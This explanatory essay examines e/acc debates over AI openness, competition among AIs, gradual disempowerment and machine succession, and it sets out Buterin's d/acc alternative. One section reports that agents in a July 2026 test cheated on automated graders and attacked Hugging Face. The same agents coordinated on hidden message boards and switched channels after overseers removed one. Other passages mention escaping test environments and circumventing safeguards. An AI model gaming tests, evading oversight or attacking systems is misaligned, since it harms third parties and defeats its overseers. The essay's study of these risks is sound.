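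Anthropic had built Fable 5 by adding safeguards to Mythos, mainly to keep the public from using Mythos's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials told the company that they had learned of a way around those safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws. It also said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying the government's standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

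Verdon says Anthropic "lost control of their own model" when the government used it for warfare against the company's wishes and the company's other customers then lost access to it. He is combining two separate disputes. In the military dispute, President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused a contract allowing the Pentagon to use them for "any lawful purpose", because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic went to court. A podcast summary from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes this dispute as being over Claude's use in classified military operations. The June order concerned models that Anthropic had launched only days before, so they can't have been the ones in dispute in February.

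Verdon also claimed that if OpenAI and Musk's xAI had had models as strong as Mythos, "we wouldn't be having this conversation". Later that month OpenAI delayed the full launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request and gave it first to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". So when a second company had a strong model, officials restrained that company too. Competition did help customers, who could keep using GPT-5.5 while Anthropic's models were unavailable.

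The government lifted the controls on 30 June, less than three weeks after imposing them. Verdon is still right that the government cut off hundreds of millions of people from a product within hours by sending one letter. This was possible because a single company ran every copy, and officials could not have recalled an open model in the same way. Critics quoted by NDTV Profit said the shutdown gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up.

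But the same fact counts against open models if the danger is real. Anthropic accepts that users will find ways around any safeguard, and relies on monitoring to catch them. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can detect attacks and shut them down. Nobody else can monitor a copy that someone runs on their own computer, and that person can retrain it to ignore its safeguards. Whether to publish the weights of a model like Mythos therefore depends on whether it would be worse to recall a model without good reason or to be unable to recall a dangerous one.

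### Rivals that share no interest in people

Yudkowsky doubts that rivalry among AIs would protect humans. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone, he argues that setting AIs against one another would stop working once they were capable enough to make bargains by reasoning about each other's code. People could not join those bargains, because they could neither check the code nor give comparable guarantees about themselves.

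The colonisation of Africa shows how this can happen among humans. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European powers agreed on rules for dividing up the continent without inviting any African state. Their intense competition for territory made matters worse for the people who lived there.

Ethiopia is the exception, and it fits Verdon's argument rather well. Emperor Menelik II obtained rifles from several competing European countries, including Italy, and his army used them to defeat an Italian invasion in 1896. He benefited from rivalry among suppliers and from the spread of weapons. But his soldiers controlled their rifles. The army would have been in a much weaker position if the rifles had had aims of their own, and Yudkowsky thinks people with advanced AIs would be in that position.

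Another hope is that powerful AIs would leave people alone because they would give up very little by doing so. The Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's light, so machines could take nearly all of it and still leave us our share. Yudkowsky replied in a 2024 essay that Bernard Arnault, then worth about $170 billion, would not give a stranger $77 merely because it was the same tiny fraction of his wealth. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has argued that even a very slight concern for humans might be enough. Having many AIs makes it more likely that at least one has such concern, but also that at least one is dangerous. The AI that cared about people would then have to be strong enough to protect them from the dangerous one.

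### What competition selects for

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from the same biology as Verdon and reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he points out that natural selection needs only individuals that differ, traits that pass to the next generation, and differences that affect how many copies each individual leaves. AI meets all three conditions because developers make many different systems, base new ones on those that did well, and drop the rest.

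Hendrycks expects this process to favour "selfish" AIs, meaning systems that spread themselves at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose two shipping companies use AI to set their prices. One requires a manager to approve every change, and the other lets the AI act at once. If the second company wins the customers, the first will probably drop the approval step. AIs that work without supervision will then have become more common, even though neither company set out to give up control.

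E/acc's supporters could answer that selection among AIs is closer to breeding than to wild evolution. For thousands of years people have kept the dogs they liked and got rid of those that bit them, and most dogs are now friendly. Competition between breeders didn't make them less friendly. If customers likewise keep the AIs that serve them well, selection should make AIs more helpful, as Verdon expects.

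A breeder can see a dog bite, but selection also works on traits that people can't see so easily. Doctors never wanted resistant bacteria, but antibiotics killed the others and left the resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, if a company removes every AI it catches cheating on a test, it may be left with those that don't cheat and those that cheat without getting caught. Better tests would help, but a company racing its rivals has less time to develop them. Hendrycks suggests shaping AI agents' goals, limiting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. All of these could exist in a world with many AIs, and he does not propose putting one AI in charge.

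In July 2026, the pseudonymous writer roon objected that one successful replicator could come to dominate. A small difference in growth is enough. If one of 1,000 equally sized AI systems doubled its number of copies every month while the others doubled theirs every two months, it would have as many copies as all its rivals combined after 20 months and make up 99.9 per cent of the total after 40. E/acc supporters' enthusiasm for selection gives them no obvious reason to intervene before one system dominates.

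Limited resources and competition usually stop such growth. Copies of an AI need chips and electricity, which other people own, and rivals can imitate a winner. Life on Earth has competed for more than three billion years without one species replacing all the others, partly because different species live in different ways. This history is good evidence against a single permanent winner, but it is less reassuring for any particular species, since most that ever lived are extinct.

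### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a danger that does not require a hostile AI. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A general who orders his troops to fire on a crowd risks their refusal. As AI takes over this work, institutions can function without human cooperation and have less reason to consider what humans want.

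Their account does not depend on anyone making a foolish choice. A translation agency replaces its translators because its competitors have done so, and a ministry lets an AI draft its rules because the drafts are better and cheaper. Each loss of influence makes the next one harder to resist. If most tax revenue comes from companies that employ hardly anyone, for example, voters who want to slow the change have less to bargain with. Citizens of some oil-funded states already have little leverage over their governments, which don't depend on them for taxes.

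Competition among AIs does not protect people here, because the competition itself displaces them. America had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. Rival manufacturers made the tractors that helped replace them, and this required no hostility toward horses.

Unlike horses, though, people can own the machines that replace them. Verdon's wish for everyone to own an AI therefore gives e/acc a serious answer to Kulveit and colleagues. A translator who owns the AI that replaces her still has an income, and governments find it harder to ignore owners than dependants. The success of this approach depends on how much an ordinary person's AI can earn in competition with those of large companies, which will have more computing power and better data. Markets alone have not spread the ownership of factories or land evenly, and Verdon does not explain why they would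 do better with AI. Owners would also have to keep making decisions themselves when their AIs make better ones.

### When destruction is cheap

Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture, debated Verdon in early 2024 on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. Leahy's main argument was that if a technology makes destruction easy, giving it to everyone is no defence. The episode, *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, has a chapter on whether designs for the F-16 fighter jet should be open source, followed by one on offence and defence.

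Publishing the designs for a fighter jet would put few jets in private hands, since building one takes factories, special metals and a great deal of money. But anyone with a copy of a harmful computer program can use it as a weapon. AI is somewhere between the two, because running a model takes computing power, and it becomes more like the program as computing gets cheaper.

According to *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, whose writer leans towards e/acc in practice, Verdon avoided Leahy's opening questions for a long time but eventually agreed that some technologies perhaps should be banned. *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* distinguishes a bold Jezos from the more moderate one who appeared in the debate, and complains that he never fully owns or disowns either position. It also credits him with excellent questions for Leahy, many of which lack good answers. The concession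 matters because, if some technologies are too dangerous to spread, e/acc supporters need evidence that a particular AI model is not one of them, and a general preference for decentralisation does not provide it.

Leahy's argument becomes clearer with numbers. Suppose N people have a weapon, each has a chance p of trying to use it in a given year, and defences stop a fraction d of the attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about

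1 − e^(−N × p × (1 − d))

The table takes p to be one in a million.

| People with the weapon | Expected attempts a year | Chance of a success with no defence | If defences stop 99 per cent | If defences stop 99.99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 per cent | 0.001 per cent | 0.00001 per cent |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 0.001 per cent |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99 per cent | 9.5 per cent | 0.1 per cent |

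If a hundred times as many people have the weapon, defenders must cut the share of attempts that succeed to a hundredth of what it was to keep the risk the same. Verdon expects them to manage it because, he says, the antidote to harmful AI is "a better AI" that strengthens computer systems and people's bodies against attack. That is plausible for email fraud, where filters can improve as fast as the fraudsters and a single failure is bearable. But one failure to stop an engineered virus could kill millions, and people would still have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine after their AI designed it. Threatening to retaliate doesn't help much either, because it doesn't deter attackers who are willing to die or can't be identified.

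The table leaves out Verdon's main concern by treating every holder as equally dangerous. A government that is one of only ten holders might be far more likely than a random citizen to misuse AI, because it could expect to win. Restricting access lowers the risk of a massacre by a few fanatics but raises the risk of oppression by the people who keep access. Verdon and Buterin discussed this trade-off in the 2026 debate that a16z published. Buterin's answer, d/acc, is to speed up defensive technologies in particular.

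### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share open models. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

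OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible to solve. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the agents found ways to cheat, then looked for ways to get the automated marker to accept their answers. They divided this research among themselves, and it came to include the attack on Hugging Face.

The incident supports Verdon's premise about drives but shows that the premise offers less safety than he suggests. These agents did not put their own survival first. Some wrote of "sacrificing" themselves for the "swarm", and one wrote that it should obey the collective, tried to delay, and then went ahead with an experiment that would make it fail individually. These phrases do not establish that the agents felt loyalty or anything else, but the agents behaved as if a shared objective mattered more than any one agent's success. They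 did not need a wish to survive to attack a company unrelated to their tests.

Verdon's comparison with *Memento* is also less reassuring than he intended. A system that forgets everything between sessions can still pursue a plan if it, or another copy of it, can read the notes it left. OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board early on, removed it and resumed the tests without understanding what it meant, according to The Indian Express' *How did OpenAI's agent swarm hack Hugging Face?*. The agents soon found another way to communicate.

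The source of the agents' shared objective is harder to identify. The obvious explanation is that training rewarded them for passing tests, so they tried to pass by any means available. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already called for companies to investigate the "motives" behind such behaviour and how training produces them. If the obvious explanation is right, the process meant to make the agents useful also taught them to cheat, which is a problem for Verdon's faith that selecting useful AIs will also select safe ones.

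### Do copies count as rivals?

One unreleased OpenAI model powered most of the attack. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5 per cent of the malicious activity, The Indian Express reports. The twelve hundred agents were not the crowd of differing AIs that e/acc wants, because they came from the same company and had much the same training and the same kind of task.

About 58 per cent of the agents joined the attack. Either each was quite likely to join by itself, in which case they shared a serious fault, or only a few were and they persuaded the others. In both cases, the copies were a poor check on one another. The LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, includes an excerpt in which one agent recognised that another was acting maliciously and refused to take part. This is evidence that copies can disagree, although the refusal did not stop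 the attack.

Supporters of e/acc can fairly say that this did not test their proposal, which is to have AIs with different makers, owners and aims. Two inspectors who each miss one fault in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but the second adds nothing if they always make the same mistakes. An AI from a rival company should make at least some different mistakes, so e/acc supporters have a good reason to want several laboratories.

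The three investigators did not have time to read all the records, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They noticed no lies in its analysis but wrote that they were "not confident" they would have detected any. Using a rival's model would have removed that particular conflict of interest.

Rival models may not differ much, because companies train them on much of the same text by similar methods. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped from their test environments to cheat. If every company's agents tend to cheat when a test is too hard, the market has less variety than the number of companies suggests.

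### Would more openness have prevented it?

E/acc's best reply is that these failures happened out of public view and show the gap in capability and knowledge that Verdon warns about. OpenAI was running its most capable system where no outsider could examine it, and no customer had ever used the model that did most of the damage. According to its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI did not work out until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the break-in public, that its own agents had probably carried it out. During those four days, neither company knew whose AI was responsible.

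Outsiders also needed OpenAI's permission to learn what had happened. Wijk and colleagues, METR's investigators, worked on OpenAI's premises for six days and focused on roughly a week of activity. They say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader of the LessWrong version still criticised the company for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, required by law if necessary.

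That remedy needs a regulator, but it does not involve publishing the model. Crash investigators publish their findings without distributing the aircraft. If OpenAI had released the weights, more researchers could have studied the model's faults, but anyone with enough computers could also have run a thousand copies of it, and nobody could have stopped them. OpenAI was able to shut down its own agents despite its mistakes.

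The Indian Express lists Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer known for publishing its models' weights, among the companies that later reported similar hacking incidents. Because these companies have quite different policies on openness, the incidents don't show that secrecy was the cause, though secrecy clearly made OpenAI's failure harder to discover.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This was her impression, and the agents were trying to get through a test and showed no sign of wanting to rule anyone. She also doubted that there would be another warning before it was too late. Verdon could use the same incident to argue for spreading AI before a single laboratory gets any further ahead. To show that this would be safe, he would need to show that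 the next thousand owners could control agents that OpenAI failed to control, even with its own security staff and every record of what the agents had done.

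## Machines as successors to humanity

Safety researchers count a permanent loss of control to machines among the worst possible outcomes. E/acc's founders leave open the possibility that it would be no great loss if the machines carried intelligence further than people could. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord write that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". A substrate is whatever a mind runs on, such as brain cells or silicon chips, and they do not value a mind more for running on brain cells.

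The founders contrast their view with transhumanism, whose supporters want to use technology to improve human beings, for instance by lengthening their lives. Jezos calls himself a post-humanist because he doesn't require future minds to start out as people. His reason is partly practical, since he and bayeslord think that "the light of consciousness/intelligence" can spread to the stars only if it moves to non-biological substrates. A ship travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would take more than 400 years to reach the nearest star. Machines could switch themselves off for the journey, but a human crew would have to eat, breathe and raise about 15 generations of children. This is a good reason to send machines to the stars, but not to do without people on Earth.

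### Three separate claims

A person who is neutral about substrates might believe only that machine minds could matter morally, so that it would be wrong to hurt one. She might also believe that it would be acceptable for such minds to replace humanity, or that people ought to hasten the replacement. The first belief doesn't imply the other two. Most people think that dogs matter morally, but they don't conclude that dogs should replace humanity. Concern for machines could even be a reason to slow down, since a company in a hurry might create millions of suffering minds before anyone knew how to recognise them.

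In 2022 the founders clearly believed that non-biological minds could matter. They wanted to hasten the arrival of those minds, and called work on the necessary technology one of the best ways to make civilisation grow. They did not write that humans should disappear. Their word for the move to machines, "transduction", means carrying something from one medium to another, as a microphone does when it turns a song into electric current, and does not imply that the original ends. Foundation for American Innovation's *Where is this all heading* puts the doctrine more starkly than they did, as a choice between accelerating "the creation of our successor species" and the collapse of civilisation.

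The founders come closest to endorsing replacement when they appeal to evolution. They argue that human civilisation would never have emerged if every ancestral species had been afraid of "evolutionary forks from itself". That may be so, but it doesn't show that our ancestors should have welcomed their own replacement. Many people alive today exist only because the Second World War brought their grandparents together, and they can be glad to be alive without thinking the war was good.

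### What Verdon says in 2026

Hsu asked Verdon how he would answer someone who is "wedded to this ape body" and feels that nothing could make up for the end of humanity. Verdon said he understood, because evolution favours creatures that want to pass on their genes. But he asked people to step outside the contest and take the side of "lifelike matter", whatever it is made of. He expects serious debate soon about whether machines are conscious.

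Verdon now talks much more about humans and machines living together. He wants a "symbiotic outcome" in which neither is a parasite on the other. He thinks AI could guide human genetics towards higher intelligence and longer lives, and suggests engineering people to suit Mars instead of letting huge numbers die there while the species adapts. Other people would merge with machines through implants, continuing what they have begun with phones and smartwatches. "Pure synthetics" would also exist, with no ties to humans at all. He expects all of this to happen and says he is at peace with it.

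This is gentler than the 2022 notes, but he still makes no commitment to human survival. He told Hsu that humans who stay biological and do not change will gradually lose fitness and die out, and he treats this as a fact to accept. He therefore seems to find replacement acceptable, at least for people who decline to change, though he does not say he wants it. He still wants to hasten machine intelligence because he regards a civilisation's total intelligence as "the ultimate good".

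One path can close off another, which is a problem for anyone who expects them all at once. Victorian landowners released American grey squirrels in Britain in the 1870s, and the greys have since replaced the native red squirrels across most of England. Symbiosis also lasts only while each partner needs the other, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that institutions run by AI may stop needing people.

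Merging with machines raises the question of who survives it. The mitochondria that power human cells descend from free-living bacteria that moved into another cell more than a billion years ago. They have kept a few dozen of what were probably thousands of genes, and they can no longer live alone. People would disagree about whether that counts as survival.

Uploading, or copying a mind into a computer, is harder still. Verdon said he would "absolutely" do it if the simulation were accurate enough. Torres (2025) argues in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that the copy would be somebody else. Computers could run two copies, one in France and one in China, and the same person cannot be in both places. If Torres is right, the founders' transduction would create new minds while the old ones died. Verdon may not mind much, since he says he doesn't need to live forever and is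 content to leave an imprint on culture and technology.

### Would unconscious machines lose?

Bostrom's argument that extinction matters far more than delay assumes that nobody would settle the galaxy if humans died out. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* points out that AIs that replaced humanity could settle it themselves. The essay still treats this "catastrophe of replacement" as a serious concern, but the wider future of Earth's intelligence would not be lost. An accelerationist can use this point to answer Bostrom, though the answer is much weaker if the machines would feel nothing.

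Jezos and bayeslord tell readers not to worry about "zombie" forms of higher intelligence, arguing that conscious forms would have a thermodynamic and evolutionary advantage over them. In philosophy, a zombie is an imagined being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experiences. It could not lose a competition with its conscious twin, because it would do everything the twin did. The founders must therefore be using the term loosely, to mean intelligent machines that perform worse because they lack consciousness.

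This requires an argument that consciousness confers an advantage, which they don't give. They would have to identify something that consciousness makes possible, then show that no unconscious machine could do it as efficiently in another way. Their own theory makes this harder. They suppose that consciousness emerges on its own once intelligence reaches a large enough scale. If so, there will be no highly intelligent unconscious machines to outcompete. Otherwise, consciousness is optional, and companies will build it in only if it is profitable.

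There is some evidence that consciousness is useful to people. Some patients with damage to the visual part of the brain have "blindsight". They report seeing nothing in part of their field of view, but when a researcher asks them to guess what is there, they do far better than chance. They rarely use this information without prompting, which suggests that conscious sight helps people act on their own initiative.

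However, that finding is about human brains, and machines may do the same things in a different way. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and hardly anyone thinks it was conscious. Consciousness might even be a commercial disadvantage, since an employer may well prefer a machine that can't become bored or distressed.

### Two futures with the same energy

Two civilisations that each capture half the energy of a star like the sun have the same Kardashev score. In one, billions of human and artificial minds might make friends, argue about mathematics and bring up children. The other might be the kind of world Bostrom has called "a Disneyland without children", where automatic factories make solar panels to power more factories and nobody feels anything.

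These two futures would have the same score, and if the empty civilisation captured 1 per cent more energy, it would rank higher. Verdon's other measures don't solve the problem. The empty civilisation would score higher on persistence if its factories outlasted the living minds, and just as high on intelligence if its computers solved as many problems.

Verdon could reply that the empty civilisation will never exist because conscious beings will outcompete it, but that prediction doesn't explain what would be wrong with an empty civilisation if one did arise. The founders evidently think something would be wrong with it, since they reassured readers about zombies. They want somebody to be there to experience the future, and the energy standard doesn't include that value.

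He could also treat energy as a rough sign that a civilisation is flourishing. It often is, since people in countries with plenty of electricity tend to live longer. But flourishing would then be the goal and energy only an estimate of it, so his complaint that pleasure is a "biased and noisy estimator" would apply to energy too.

Some supporters of succession require more than power from a successor. Torres describes one of them, Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who held a symposium on the subject in a San Francisco mansion in June 2025. Faggella wants people to create a "worthy successor" with more capability and more moral value than all of humanity. It is hard to say who would judge its moral value, but this standard at least lets him reject the empty factories.

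### Land, Sutton and the optimists

The philosopher Vincent Lê writes in a June 2026 essay, quoted by Science and Culture Today, that Land has no interest in preserving any human population. In Lê's reading, Land finds joy in the thought that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", and people can contribute only by getting out of the way. Verdon, by contrast, offers people longer and healthier lives.

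Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), makes a case for succession that does not need e/acc's physics. He set it out for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
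2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will inevitably pass to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented. Power could pass to augmented humans without machines replacing anyone, for example if our great-grandchildren have implants that make them cleverer. His last step, from intelligence to power, is also doubtful as a general rule. Intelligence helped humans dominate other animals, but the cleverest people rarely run countries, and the owners of an intelligent machine might keep the power it brings them. Countries can also hold back from a technology without sharing a single point of view. Many have banned human cloning, and nobody is known to have cloned a human, although the temptation is much weaker than with AI.

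Sutton accepts that succession could turn out well or badly, but he thinks people should be proud of it. He describes a universe in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. He says parents make intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, whereas people will understand the minds they design. Today's AI doesn't fit this description well, because developers train large models and then struggle to work out how the models reach their answers. In this respect, developers are closer to parents than Sutton suggests.

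Sutton also says people can choose whether to see the machines as their offspring or as something alien. Patel replied that kinship is not enough, since the Nazis were human and we would be alarmed if they were going to inherit the future. He compared AI to children, saying that parents shouldn't plan their children's careers but should teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach, then suggested that change should be voluntary instead of imposed. This condition helps his critics, because a voluntary succession will not take place if most people don't want successors.

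Sutton is less guarded in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, which reports that he expected superintelligent agents to take several decades and called the outcome an "unalloyed good". He has also argued that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. He may be right if they are conscious, but people could also avoid enslaving such machines by not building them.

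Many people who use the e/acc label do not want machines to replace humanity. Tan described the core of the movement as technological optimism, and Andreessen looked forward in his 2023 manifesto to a human population of 50 billion. These supporters can agree with Verdon about regulation today, but they would have a reason to stop agreeing if machines began to push people aside.

### The prospect of human extinction

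Ellen Huet, reporting for Bloomberg News, called some of e/acc's ideas "deeply unsettling", especially Verdon's post-humanism and the view that natural selection could lead AI to replace humans as the dominant species. Hendrycks makes a similar forecast as a warning. Verdon wants to speed up the process, so he has to explain why the result would be good as well as why it is likely.

Torres objects to the way supporters of succession use the word "humanity". Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Someone who counts digital descendants as human can claim to oppose human extinction while caring only about the final kind. Torres calls this view "pro-extinctionism" and thinks it is close to the mainstream in Silicon Valley.

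Verdon wants civilisation to last, so he opposes final extinction, but he never says that terminal extinction would be bad in itself. "Pro-extinctionist" is still too strong a word for him, though it fits the philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres quotes as arguing that people should "engineer our extinction" once artificial creatures could make better use of the planet's resources. In a 2025 journal article, Torres also discusses "equivalence views", on which extinction is bad only because of how it happens, for example because people die in pain. Verdon is closer to these views, since he wants to avoid unnecessary suffering along the way but mentions no other loss.

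Torres also applies the charge to people with opposite goals. Torres includes Yudkowsky because he said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about one another. But Yudkowsky campaigns for a ban on superintelligence because he expects the ones people would actually build to be nothing like that.

Verdon's best answer to Torres is that no species stays the same. He told Hsu that human genes would go on drifting even if people shut down every machine, so it is unclear what preserving humanity would mean. This is a fair point against anyone who wants to keep *Homo sapiens* exactly as it is, but gradual change is different from replacement. English has changed so much in a thousand years that few people today can read *Beowulf* in the original, yet parents and children could always understand each other. A conqueror who banned English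 would also change the language people speak, and English speakers would have good reason to resist him.

People may also value human continuation for its own sake. A couple who love their daughter would not exchange her for a cleverer child, and they need not think other children matter less. Verdon traces such attachments to natural selection, but by his own account selection also produced the drive to persist, on which he bases his ethics.

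Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) describes a crisis for humanism, the philosophy that starts from human value and agency, and asks what would be left for humanity if machines did everything better. The question mainly troubles people who think humans matter because of what they can do. Most families don't value a grandmother less when she retires, and people still play chess although computers have beaten the best players for decades.

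Wanting humanity to continue is a good reason not to build machines that would replace us. It would not justify cruelty to conscious machines that already existed, so the reason is strongest before anyone builds them.

### The comparison with an Earth-centred universe

Jezos and bayeslord predict that people will look back on human-centred views of intelligence as we now look back on geocentrism, the belief that the sun and planets circle the Earth. The comparison works well for theories of what intelligence is, because people can mistake the human mind for the pattern of every other mind, just as early astronomers mistook their view from Earth for the structure of the universe. Verdon points to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a task nobody can do in their head. Reason quotes him, as Jezos, mocking rivals for building "an artificial god in the human image".

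Verdon gives a second example from physics. From a distance, the edge of a black hole looks like a place where something drastic happens, but in theory a traveller falling through it would notice nothing special. He thinks the arrival of human-level AI is similar, and seems like a break only because people measure intelligence by their own abilities. The example is less reassuring than he intends because, as he acknowledges, a traveller who crosses the edge can't come back.

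The comparison with geocentrism supports the claim that machine minds could matter morally, because the belief that only brain cells can support a mind worth caring about may turn out to be a similar mistake. But it doesn't show that it would be acceptable for machines to replace us. Geocentrism was a false belief about where the Earth is, and astronomers corrected it with evidence. People can want humanity to continue without believing that humans are at the centre of anything, just as an astronomer who knows that the Earth is a small planet orbiting an ordinary star can still want it to survive.

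## Defensive acceleration: Vitalik Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin shares e/acc's excitement about technology, but he wants people to survive it and stay in charge. He published "My techno-optimism" in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He ended the essay by calling humans "the brightest star" in the known universe, because nothing else in it tries to be good. He named his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for defence, decentralisation, democracy and differential. The plan is to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, without giving a small group power over everyone else.

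### What he accepts from e/acc, and what he rejects

Buterin agrees with e/acc that technology has greatly benefited people. His main evidence is a chart of life expectancy over the past century. The world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine are far larger. He concludes that delaying technological progress by even ten years would do great harm.

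Buterin also distrusts concentrated power. In 2023 he ran nine polls on social media asking whether people would rather let one body monopolise advanced AI for ten years or delay it by ten years for everybody. A majority chose delay in every poll, and by at least two to one in seven of them. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that people who follow a cryptocurrency founder probably disliked central control already. The polls also left out e/acc's preferred option of letting everyone have the technology at once.

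Buterin disagrees with e/acc about the direction of technological progress. He thinks some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and that companies chasing profit build too few of the reliable ones. For example, a school that buys air filters also protects its pupils' families, who don't pay for the filters. Nielsen makes the same point about Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He complains that Buterin's 2023 essay never explained how to change the market to make safety profitable.

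### Attack, defence and control

In Buterin's theory, technology that makes people easier to protect lets them leave one another alone. Technology that makes them easier to attack keeps them in fear until somebody strong takes charge as their protector, and such a protector is hard to remove. In a 2024 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that life on the Mongolian steppe taught people to conquer or be conquered, and that he wants the world to have more mountains and rivers. His favourite example of a place that is easy to defend is Switzerland, though geography can't explain everything, since the Swiss did not let women vote in national elections until 1971.

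Medieval castles show why he needs a second distinction. They favoured defence, but the lords inside used them to rule the peasants outside. So he also asks who controls a technology. The two distinctions give four combinations:

| | A few people control it | Many people can control it |
|---|---|---|
| **Favours attack** | Nuclear missiles | Instructions for making a dangerous virus |
| **Favours defence** | Constant state surveillance that catches bombers | Air filters |

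D/acc means speeding up technologies that are both decentralised and defensive. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) criticises people who want decentralised AI but pay too little attention to defence. He argues that they may prevent a dictatorship but leave everyone exposed to catastrophe. He rejects centralised safety because central authorities are often a source of danger themselves, citing the World Health Organization, which he blames for taking years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He also rejects a general slowdown because whoever cheats will get ahead, though he accepts that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have worked so far.

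### Four kinds of defence

For physical resilience, Buterin recommends solar power and batteries. An attacker can black out a city by destroying a power station with one missile, but would have to hit houses with their own panels one by one.

In biological defence, Buterin emphasises clean indoor air. Air filters are also nearly useless as weapons. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that disappears within two months because buildings already filter their air, and because 60 per cent of people wear a mask or stay at home when a pocket tester detects the virus. The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose each patient would otherwise infect three others, and filters halve that to 1.5. If the 60 per cent who take precautions prevent two-thirds of the infections they would have caused, the number falls by another 40 per cent, to 0.9. A thousand cases then lead to 900, then 810, and the outbreak eventually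 dies out.

Buterin's cyber defences include zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A phone can prove to a website that the phone's owner is over 18 without giving her name or birthday. Because the website never collects her passport details, thieves can't steal them from it.

Buterin praises Community Notes as a way to defend the information environment. The system lets users of Musk's social network X add corrections to misleading posts, and it shows a correction widely only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. A large faction therefore can't get a correction shown by numbers alone, and no editor decides what is true. The method probably works worst on the most divisive subjects, where few corrections will please both sides.

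### An older idea from Bostrom

Bostrom proposed something similar in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He thought that people probably couldn't prevent a profitable technology from being developed, but could change the order in which technologies arrive. His "differential technological development" means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. If a vaccine arrives five years before anyone can make the virus, people are much safer than if it arrives five years after, even though they end up with both technologies in either case.

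*Beyond Defensive Technology* describes d/acc as a version of Bostrom's idea that emphasises speeding up defence more than slowing attack, whereas Bostrom stressed both. Buterin also adds decentralisation, which Bostrom's idea doesn't require. In one of the futures Buterin warns against, everybody wears a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. That scenario comes from a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considered how a very vulnerable world might protect itself.

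### Liability and a switch for the world's chips

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that d/acc would take too long. Critics argued that if AI as capable as people is three years away, and superintelligence three years after that, the world can't finish building its defences in time, so governments must also slow AI down. He answered in January 2025 with two proposals.

Buterin would begin with legal liability. People who use an AI would pay for the damage they do with it, which would give them a reason to choose systems that follow their instructions. Many users couldn't pay for a disaster, so the companies that develop models or run them for others would be liable too. He also suggests making people liable for equipment that an AI takes over. If an AI hijacked a laboratory's DNA synthesizer to produce a virus, the laboratory would owe damages, so laboratories would have a reason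 to secure their machines.

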